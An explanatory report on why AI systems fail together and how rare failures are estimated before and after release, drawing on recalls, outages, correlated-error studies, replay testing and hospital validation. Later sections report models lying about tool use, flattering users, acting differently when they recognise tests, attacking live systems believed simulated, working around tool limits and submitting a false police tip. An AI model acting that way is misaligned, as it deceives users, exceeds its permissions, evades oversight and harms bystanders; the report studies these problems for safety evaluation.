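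The problem came back in November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways after three of them drove into restricted construction zones near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. A fourth tried to get past a police car that was deliberately slowing traffic. Days later, Waymo filed two more recalls, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. One concerned closed freeway lanes and the other junctions where a person directs traffic. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane fault, but it was still working on a fix when it filed the recall.

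## Failures shared by every copy

Waymo's two recalls in November 2026 covered its entire driverless fleet, because every vehicle's software had the same faults. Shared faults are a danger of deploying many copies, in addition to the differences between sites. Multiplying the failure rate by the number of uses gives the same expected number of failures whether they happen one at a time or all on the same day.

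In a hypothetical case, 1,000 hospitals rely on an AI tool to read scans, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance this year of a flaw that makes its tool unusable. The flaws could be independent, such as mistakes in each hospital's installation, or a single flaw in the shared model could stop the tool everywhere.

| Hospitals affected | Probability with independent flaws | Probability with one shared flaw |
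|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 37% | 0 |
| 2 to 9 | 26% | 0 |
| 10 to 999 | about 1 in 9 million | 0 |
| All 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.1% |
| Expected number | 1 | 1 |

Each hospital runs the same risk in both columns, but a national health service should care a great deal about the difference. A hospital that loses its tool can send urgent scans to another hospital, but if all 1,000 lose it on the same morning, they have nowhere to send them, and there may not be enough radiologists to read them all.

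The shared flaw is also harder to learn about from experience. Independent flaws turn up in most years, so the health service soon learns roughly how common they are. With the shared flaw, 999 years in 1,000 pass without a failure. Running the same model in 1,000 hospitals also provides only one observation of whether a new model contains such a flaw. By the formula for failure-free tests, a developer would need about 3,000 releases without such a flaw to have 95% frequentist confidence that fewer than 1 release in 1,000 has one. No developer of medical AI is likely to have released that many models.

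### Common-cause failure

Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when a single cause disables several parts at once, including parts meant to back each other up. Suppose a plant has two cooling pumps, and each fails to start once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail once in a million attempts. But if both run on a power supply that fails once in 10,000 attempts, the plant loses both pumps about 100 times as often.

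*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986), a study of software, mentions an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Spare parts protect well against wear because separate parts tend to wear out at different times, but *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes that they don't automatically protect against design faults. Two copies of a program contain the same faults and fail on the same inputs.

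Some engineers proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification and the system uses the majority answer. If three programs each failed independently once in 1,000 uses, two or more would fail together only about 3 times in a million uses.

To test the assumption of independence, Knight and Leveson asked students at two universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and told them not to discuss the work with one another. All 27 programs passed 200 acceptance tests, and Knight and Leveson then ran each one on a million more. The programs were very good, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 127 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of those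 tests.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For instance, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers.

Programs written by people who never speak to each other can still fail on the same inputs if some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1 input in 100 is hard, and each program has an even chance of getting a hard input wrong but never fails on an easy one. Each program then fails on 1 input in 200. If their failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 1 input in 40,000, but here they do so on 1 in 400.

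Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from one small problem and might not extend to others. They concluded only that voting may help less than the theory predicts, not that it is useless.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents from several companies, in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the agents had used the wrong circle in the same geometry problem. Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one bad program accounted for more than half of the single-program failures, and the other 47 averaged about 173. Most of the improvement therefore came from outvoting that one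 program.

### Different models with the same mistakes

A hospital worried about a flaw in its model could have a second company's model check the answers. How much this helps depends on how often the two are wrong together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, they both accept the same false claim at a rate of

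p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose the main model accepts 10% of false claims and the checker accepts 5%. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same 0.5% of false claims, so the checker would miss a twentieth of the main model's errors. If their errors instead had a correlation of 0.25, both would accept the same 2.1%, and the checker would miss about a fifth. That correlation is about the average that Gorbett and colleagues found between the answers of 15 models.

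Buying the second model from another company helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Some of this agreement may come from tempting wrong options or errors in the answer key. But agreement was higher between more accurate models, even after the team accounted for models having the same developer, so the mistakes that better models still make seem more likely to be shared.

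Adding more models runs into the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models judged about 1,000 items. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so their nine votes were worth about as much as 2.2 independent ones (9/(1 + 8 × 0.39)). All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

Knowing exactly how often each pair of models fails together isn't enough to determine how often all of them do. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of the questions, and each pair is wrong together on a quarter, as they would be if their errors were independent. All three could be wrong together on a quarter of the questions, or on none.

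Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured shared failures in 67 models from 21 providers, including some of the leading models of mid-2026. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, so no vote among them could have produced the right answer to those problems. That failure rate of 5.2% is about two and a half times what a standard statistical model predicts from the pairwise correlations, though with only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

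Diversity helps somewhat. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found that voting among five AI-written programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the gain that independence would have allowed, and that share fell below 30% when one model had written all the programs. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) found that groups of five models chosen for how differently they produce text gave about a tenth fewer wrong majority answers than other equally capable groups. These gains are useful but much smaller than the thousandfold improvements that engineers calculate for independent backups.

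### People whom every system fails

A shared flaw can also affect the same person repeatedly. If a diagnostic tool misses a patient's unusual tumour, a second hospital using the same tool will probably miss it too, so the second opinion adds little information.

Most of the research on this problem is about hiring. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, use the term *algorithmic monoculture* for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a crop if all the plants are alike. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that algorithmic monoculture can do harm even without a comparable shock.

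In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in a random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second takes the next name on the same list and loses the second opinion its own ranking would have given. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, an algorithm can be accurate enough for both firms to prefer it but not accurate enough to make up for that loss. The two firms then hire worse people on average than if neither had used it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in a related model and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare in that model. The effect also depends on firms choosing from one pool, so it shouldn't arise between hospitals that treat different patients.

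The harm to individuals carries over more easily. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures it by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. If three employers each reject 20% of applicants independently, 0.8% of applicants should be rejected by all three. If the actual share is 4%, the ratio is 5. If the employers use identical systems, the share is 20% and the ratio is 25. In the paper's experiments, systems that shared training data reliably had higher ratios. Systems built on the same foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to many tasks, gave mixed results that depended on the method of adaptation.

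Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, later studied about 4 million real applications to 156 employers that all used pymetrics, a company whose algorithms score applicants on how they play online games. Of the people who applied for ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4% from all ten. If every application had independently faced the average rejection rate of 41.8%, the figure would have been about 0.02%. Part of the gap may arise because people who get a job stop applying, which leaves a higher share of weaker candidates among those who apply ten times. But some employers used the same model, and pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, so some repeated rejections were automatic.

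In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that the worry about exclusion is overstated. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will be left without work however many algorithms the employers use. This reasoning holds for jobs but not for diagnoses, because missing one patient's cancer doesn't help a hospital find another's. When every hospital uses the same tool, more patients may go undiagnosed at every hospital they visit.

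### The CrowdStrike outage

An accident with ordinary software shows how fast a shared flaw can spread. CrowdStrike's security program, Falcon, runs deep inside a computer's operating system and watches for attacks. On 19 July 2024, the company sent customers a small file describing new kinds of attack, and the file made Windows crash. It was live for 78 minutes and crashed more than eight million devices, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Those were under 1% of all Windows devices, but hospitals cancelled appointments, television stations went off air and flights were disrupted, according to The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown*. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* says that computers running Linux or macOS don't use the file and were unaffected.

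CrowdStrike had tested this type of update in March. According to a timeline in The Hacker News (2024), it released one that month and three more in April, then relied on the March testing when it released the July file. The fault was a mismatch in the number of inputs, which the company's validation had missed. Four releases without a failure were also weak evidence that the next would work. Even if the releases were independent draws from the same source, the 95% upper confidence bound on the next one's chance of failure would be 53%.

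A central correction is quick only if the broken copies can still receive it. CrowdStrike protected computers that hadn't loaded the file by withdrawing it, but those that had crashed kept restarting. Customers got many of them working within hours, and about 99% of the usual number were online by 29 July, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024).

AI developers can change a model for all their customers just as fast, as OpenAI did in 2025 with an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. CrowdStrike's flaw would have been easy to find, because testing the file on a few ordinary Windows computers would probably have crashed them. Flaws are much harder to find when they do nothing until a shared trigger sets them off, such as a particular date or an attacker's message. An attacker who finds a weakness in one copy can also use it against all of them on the same day.

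### What uniform systems do better

Sharing a model also lets its users learn from one another's failures. Suppose a fault causes one harmful failure in every 100,000 uses, and 1,000 hospitals each use the model 100 times a day. Together, the hospitals will have about one failure a day. If the developer needs ten reports to recognise the fault and then two weeks to fix it, about 24 failures will occur before the fix is ready.

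If each hospital instead had its own model, with its own fault of the same severity, each would see a failure about once every 1,000 days and would need 27 years to collect ten reports. Over five years, the 1,000 hospitals would have about 1,800 failures between them, but hardly any hospital would have enough reports to find the cause of its model's failures.

Suppose N hospitals each have f failures a day, it takes k reports to recognise a fault, and a repair takes d days. A fault shared by all the hospitals then causes about k + Nfd failures before it is repaired, while a different fault at each hospital causes about Nk + Nfd in total. The Nfd failures during the repair are the same in both cases, but a shared fault only has to be recognised once.

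This calculation assumes that all the hospitals run the same version and report to the same place. If hospitals tune their own copies, a fault found at one may not exist at another. The correction also has to work, and Waymo's school-bus fix may not have worked.

Uniformity can also make unfairness easier to find. Hedden and Raghavan point out that when one algorithm makes all the decisions, its bias shows directly in the outcomes and can be removed in one place. With many algorithms, the outcomes depend on how the algorithms interact, and an investigator may struggle to tell which one is responsible for any unfairness.

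A shared model is probably the safer choice when its failures are scattered, people notice them, and the developer can repair the fault before it does much harm. That advantage disappears when all the copies fail before anyone can react, as happened with CrowdStrike, or when a failure leaves no clear trace to report. Diversity is then worth paying for, especially in the backup. A health service could run one model in all its hospitals and still have radiologists read some scans without it, so they could take over urgent cases if the model failed everywhere.

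## Estimating rare failures of language models before release

The zero-failure bound and conformal prediction both need test cases that resemble a sample of real uses, and nobody can say in advance what the uses of a general-purpose language model will be. A sepsis model receives the same kinds of measurements at every hospital, and a car's cameras always show some sort of road, but people can send a language model any text. Copies of one model may be writing a school essay, advising someone on a drug dose and repairing a payroll program at the same time.

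### Whether there is a distribution to sample from

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) argues that mathematics alone can't solve this problem. A statistician can assign a probability to every possible conversation, but real conversations may not follow those probabilities. What a user types next depends on the user's goals, the model's last reply, the design of the interface and the task. Past conversations don't show how these influences will combine in future. An average benchmark score is therefore no guarantee for a particular use unless someone can justify the assumption that connects the two.

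Two medical studies illustrate the gap between test results and ordinary use. In one, doctors put 222 patient questions to four public chatbots and judged between 5% and 13% of the answers unsafe, depending on the chatbot. Those rates apply only to that list of questions, and the study doesn't estimate how often patients get unsafe answers in ordinary use. In the other, 1,298 people worked through ten medical scenarios. The models did well on their own, but people who used them identified the relevant conditions less accurately than people who used their usual sources. Some users left out information the model needed, which a researcher writing test questions would normally include.

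One reply is that developers don't need to define the pool because they have records of it. A random sample of last month's conversations is probably a decent guide to next month's. Mukundan and colleagues accept a similar argument for narrow uses, where a bounded workflow may allow a defensible distribution of test cases. A hospital that uses a model only to summarise discharge notes can draw its test cases from its own notes.

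Releasing a general-purpose model, however, can itself cause a covariate shift by changing what people ask. If a new version seems better at medicine, people may ask it more medical questions. If it fails more often on those than on others, its overall failure rate will rise. OpenAI has some evidence on how much this matters in practice.

### Getting the answer right every time

Testers also have to decide how many times to ask each question, because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random and can answer the same question differently. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants, and the team collected six answers to each question from each model.

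The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Their chance of answering all four variants correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers, averaged only 86%. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 7 percentage points on a single try and by 29 points when all 16 answers had to be right.

If errors were independent, a model that was right 97% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The best models do better than that because their errors cluster on particular questions, which also makes the errors easier to miss. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the four-variant groups with any errors had them in only one variant. A tester who tried one variant at random would miss such a fault three times out of four. Different models also tended to fail on the same variant, like the correlated errors described above.

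The team kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had got wrong, so these percentages aren't failure rates in ordinary use. About three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images. Even so, a customer who relies on many answers in a row should expect results much worse than the single-try accuracy.

### Forecasting the worst queries

Dangerous failures are rare enough that an ordinary test may not produce any. Suppose a developer tries 1,000 requests for instructions on making a poison gas and the model refuses them all. At 95% confidence, the failure rate for such requests could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from the same requests by measuring how close each one came to getting the instructions.

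A query's *elicitation probability*, p, is the chance that a single answer to the query shows the harmful behaviour. A developer can estimate p by collecting many answers to the same query. If the behaviour is producing one particular harmful sentence, the developer can instead calculate p from the probabilities that the model gives to each successive word.

The method converts each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. It then uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to predict record floods. If the scores have a Gumbel tail, the logarithm of the share of queries above a high score falls in a straight line as the score increases. The developer fits that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it to find the score that only one query in 100,000, for instance, would exceed.

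The straight line means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies ln p by the same fraction. In the invented example below, that fraction is two-thirds, so the probability rises from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ and then to about 10⁻²·⁷.

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | forecast |
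| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | forecast |

A developer who collected one answer to each of the 1,000 test queries would almost certainly see no failures. But the worst of a million queries would cause a failure about once in every 15 attempts.

Harm can also come from many queries that are each very unlikely to succeed. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. Jones and colleagues also use the fitted line to forecast this combined risk.

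The researchers tried the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the probability of failure on the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were that close. The average error was equivalent to a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by far more than a factor of ten, although most of the probabilities were tiny. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error because it understates the risk.

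In a smaller experiment, the team collected full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key word from the harmful instructions. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether any query would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

All these forecasts assume that the test queries and the real ones come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model and that users may find new uses for it. Their simulated deployments were at most about 1,000 times as large as the tests, but they say that deployed models process billions of queries a day. Forecasting a single day's use from 1,000 test queries would therefore mean extending a line fitted to ten points to at least a million times as many queries. They expect the method to work at that scale, but checking it would be too expensive.

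### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI has tried to get closer to the right distribution by testing new models on real conversations. Three of its researchers described this approach in a December 2025 blog post, *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations*. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues later compared the approach's forecasts with what happened after release.

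They start with a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. Another model grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of replies that show each kind is the forecast for that kind. After the release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

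| Misbehaviour | Previous model, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast was 21 times too low for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do a calculation while behaving as if it had searched for something. Most forecasts for this release and two earlier ones were within a factor of two to five of the observed rate. The team revised the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the outcomes.

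A developer could instead assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. Overall, the replay forecasts for GPT-5.4 were not significantly better than this assumption. They were more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But that comparison favours replay, because it includes only cases where assuming no change was bound to be wrong, and a developer can't identify those cases before the release.

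Replay did better at predicting whether a problem would get worse. Across three releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate of some kind of prohibited content changed by that much. Replay got the direction right in 12 of them, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts got it right in 7.

The experiment also tests whether past traffic is a good enough guide to future traffic. Williams and colleagues separated the error caused by using old conversations from the error caused by an imperfect copy of ChatGPT's software. If the copy had been perfect, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. Even forecasts based on public conversations from 2023 and 2024 were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations.

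So for fairly common misbehaviour in chat, changes in what people ask seem to matter less than Mukundan and colleagues' argument might suggest. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were versions of the same product with similar uses. A new model that could manage a user's bank account would get requests unlike any in the old conversations. The sample also left out business accounts and other companies' products built on OpenAI's models, so it provides little evidence about most hospitals and workplaces that use these models.

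Replay can't reliably find very rare failures either. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. If people had a billion conversations a day with the model, that failure would happen about 100 times a day.

Agents are harder to replay because they edit files and send requests to other computers. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to forecast. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model simulate the responses of the agent's tools. At first, a model that compared real and simulated sessions mistook the simulated one for real only 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, when the team gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, and records of earlier tool responses.

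### The GPT-4o update

Even conversations with real users can't reveal a failure if the developer measures the wrong thing. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted conversations in which the model praised bad business ideas and encouraged people who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

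In a post that May, OpenAI explained that the update had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers as a training signal. Together, the changes had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The update had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small share of users who were given it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured flattery. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the scores and the users' reactions.

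The trial with users sampled from almost exactly the right distribution, since these were ordinary people using ChatGPT for their own purposes. But it measured whether they liked the answers, and people often like flattery, so the update's flattery probably improved the result. A larger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident in the update.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built. Replaying old conversations might have exposed the flattery, but only if a grader had been looking for it. Williams and colleagues run an automated search for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed. They report that it would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but this is only one example, and the behaviour was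 fairly common.

### When a model recognises a test

A model may also behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own sessions and asked whether each was a test or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the sessions from each group of standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. Obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions, made most of the tests recognizable.

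In the worst case, this could make a clean test almost worthless. Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 real uses but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 99% of test cases. A test of 10,000 cases then contains only 100 that could reveal the problem, and the model has about a 90% chance of passing. After a clean test, the 95% frequentist upper bound on the failure rate should therefore be 3 in 100, not 3 in 10,000.

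Models may be far from this worst case, because recognising a test when asked is different from acting on that knowledge. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that it was being tested in 27% of sessions in one group of tests for misaligned behaviour and 1.2% in another, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

Recognising a test doesn't always make a model look safer. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied agents that meet a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. All six models they studied made the right choice less often in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. A model that guesses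 the wrong purpose may therefore do badly on a test for reasons that have little to do with its behaviour elsewhere.

Developers can't correct for the effect of test awareness until they know its size and direction. Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 linked signs of test awareness inside the model to a specific choice in 43% of sessions, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, points out that Anthropic gives little indication of how those choices would have differed without that awareness.

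A model can also mistake a real situation for a simulation. In incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, Claude models carried out cyberattack exercises that they had been told were simulations, while connected to the real internet. When the company edited one record to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still attacked.

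### Tests on real websites

Running a test in the real world is one way to make it realistic, but any failures then happen there too. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour that the company found in Claude models. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies.

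In the best-documented case, on 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. Claude's instructions told it never to log in, create an account, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they didn't rule out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Claude submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description.

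The police website marked the tip as spam, so it never reached an investigator. The department knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic contacted it on 7 October, more than eleven weeks later, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable".

Choosing web pages at random is a sensible way to look for failures that nobody has thought of, and here it found one. The instructions listed five kinds of dangerous action, but a false witness statement didn't clearly fall under any of them. Anthropic says that most of the behaviours in its report were forms of "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. The false statement doesn't fit that description well, because nothing seems to have blocked Claude. A test only for persistence could easily have missed it.

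Anthropic says the cases it has identified so far had minimal real-world impact. The false tip did little damage mainly because a spam filter that Anthropic didn't control caught it, and another police force's website might not have. These cases also don't provide a failure rate, because they include only what the company has found.

Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It has also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches these actions. Cutting off access protects outside websites, but a model that can reach only imitation websites may more easily tell that it is being tested.

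## Testing at each site, releasing in stages and monitoring

Once a hospital has bought an AI tool, it can test the tool with its own patients, equipment and staff, which the developer had no way to do. It can do much of this testing before the tool affects anyone's care. The developer can also release the tool at a few sites first and expand only while those sites have no serious problems. These measures can't rule out harm, but they limit the damage a hidden fault can do before somebody finds it.

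### Comparing the hospital's patients with the developer's

The easiest check requires no outcome data. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues, 2026) uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each patient's record into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the record from them. An autoencoder trained only on the developer's patients rebuilds similar records well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the size of the error measures how unusual a new patient is. The developer can send the trained autoencoder to every customer without sharing any patient records.

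They tried this on 10,693 patients at five Dutch hospitals who had a heart valve replaced through a catheter. They treated each hospital in turn as the new site and used a model trained on the other four to predict which of its patients would die within 30 days. At all five, the predictions were markedly worse for unfamiliar patients. Two hospitals had few such patients, and the team thinks these hospitals could use the model as it is, provided that a check flags unfamiliar patients and withholds their predictions. At the other three, a substantial share of patients were unfamiliar, so the team recommends adapting the model.

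The size of the gap is hard to interpret because the team measured error with the Brier score, which rises when deaths are more common, even if the predictions are perfect. The score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for a death, 0 for survival). With perfect predictions, it averages 0.029 in a group where everyone has a 3% risk of death and 0.056 where everyone has a 6% risk. If the unfamiliar patients were also sicker, even a perfect model would have shown part of the gap.

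One of the Dutch hospitals may have had concept shift, which comparing inputs can't detect. Even after the team reweighted that hospital's patients to resemble those at the other four, the model did clearly worse on them than in its internal test.

### Silent trials

In a silent trial, a hospital runs the tool on its current patients but hides the results from the people treating them. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one in Toronto, for a model that used ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which had an obstruction that would need surgery. The model's AUROC was 0.90 on held-out images but 0.50 in the silent trial, which was run on 150 patients in late 2020. In that trial, it classified every kidney as obstructed.

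The team first suspected a difference in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and had more of their obstructions on the right side. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause turned out to be the image format, because the training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUROC rose to 0.85, and after they retrained the model it was 0.91 in another silent trial.

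The threshold still needed adjusting, though a hospital that looked only at the AUROC could have thought the problem was solved. In the original test, the model had wrongly flagged 31% of the unobstructed kidneys. With the file format corrected, it wrongly flagged 68% in the first silent trial, and the retrained model wrongly flagged 46% in the next one.

Silent running also keeps the tool from changing the outcomes it predicts, as in the Mass General Brigham study of Epic's sepsis model. A British team also silently ran an AI product that reads chest X-rays, and used the results to configure it and prepare its safety documents, according to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*. But a silent trial can't show whether a busy night nurse would respond to an alarm, or whether doctors would trust the tool too much. A hospital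 can learn that only by letting staff see the tool's output, preferably on one ward first.

Hospitals don't yet agree on how to run silent trials. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a worldwide review that found huge variation in the trials' methods and in how they judged the tools. When a vendor says its product passed a silent trial, the buyer therefore needs to ask how long the trial ran and what it measured.

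### How long a small hospital would have to wait

For local validation, statisticians usually advise collecting at least 100 events, and preferably 200, where an event is a case of whatever the tool predicts. If a tool catches 80% of cases, the 95% margin of error on that figure is about 18 percentage points either way in a test with 20 events, 8 points with 100 events and about 5.5 with 200.

The waiting time is the number of events needed divided by the number that occur each year. The table shows this time for a hypothetical hospital that uses the tool on 2,000 patients a year.

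| Patients who have the event | Events a year | Years to reach 100 | Years to reach 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 1 | 2 |
| 1% | 20 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.2% | 4 | 25 | 50 |

Large hospitals can have the same difficulty with rare outcomes. The five hospitals in the Dutch study had the most patients of the 16 in the dataset, which covers 11 years. Their patient numbers and death rates imply only about 45 to 81 deaths each, so none could have reached 100 deaths. Much of the evidence would also be out of date after a wait that long, as EuroSCORE's drift over a decade illustrates.

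Sepsis is common enough for local testing to be practical. The two critical access hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study together had 102 cases in almost six months, so each would probably reach 100 in about a year. Hospitals can often shorten the wait by running the tool on old records, if those records contain the same inputs in the same form. But testing a safety claim about dangerous delays in treatment requires 100 such delays, which are much rarer than sepsis.

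A hospital needs far fewer cases to detect a gross failure. The Toronto model was supposed to clear 69% of unobstructed kidneys. At that rate, the chance of it wrongly flagging all of the first ten unobstructed patients would have been about 1 in 120,000. A silent trial of a few weeks can therefore be worth running, even at a hospital that could never estimate the tool's accuracy to within a few percentage points.

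### Adjusting the tool to the site

A hospital that finds a problem can often recalibrate the tool by changing its alert threshold or rescaling its predicted risks, but this also takes data. Suppose a model predicts 20 deaths and 16 patients die. Multiplying every risk by 0.8 would make the totals match, but the 95% confidence interval for the correct multiplier runs from about 0.46 to 1.30, so the adjustment could easily make the predictions worse.

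Language models that summarise medical records can leave out important information. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a recalibration method for catching these omissions. A second model scores each sentence of the original record for importance and for how likely the summary is to have missed it. If both scores are above their thresholds, the system highlights the sentence for a doctor to check. The method chooses the two thresholds together, using local documents with known omissions, and aims for 95% confidence that on average no more than 15% of a document's omissions go unhighlighted.

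This takes at least 19 local documents, for the same reason that a failure-free test needs a minimum length. With fewer, even a perfect result can't rule out a true miss rate above 15% at the 5% level. A system with a 15% miss rate would still highlight every omission in n documents with probability 0.85ⁿ, which first falls below 5% when n is 19. More documents let the hospital use stricter thresholds, so doctors have fewer sentences to check.

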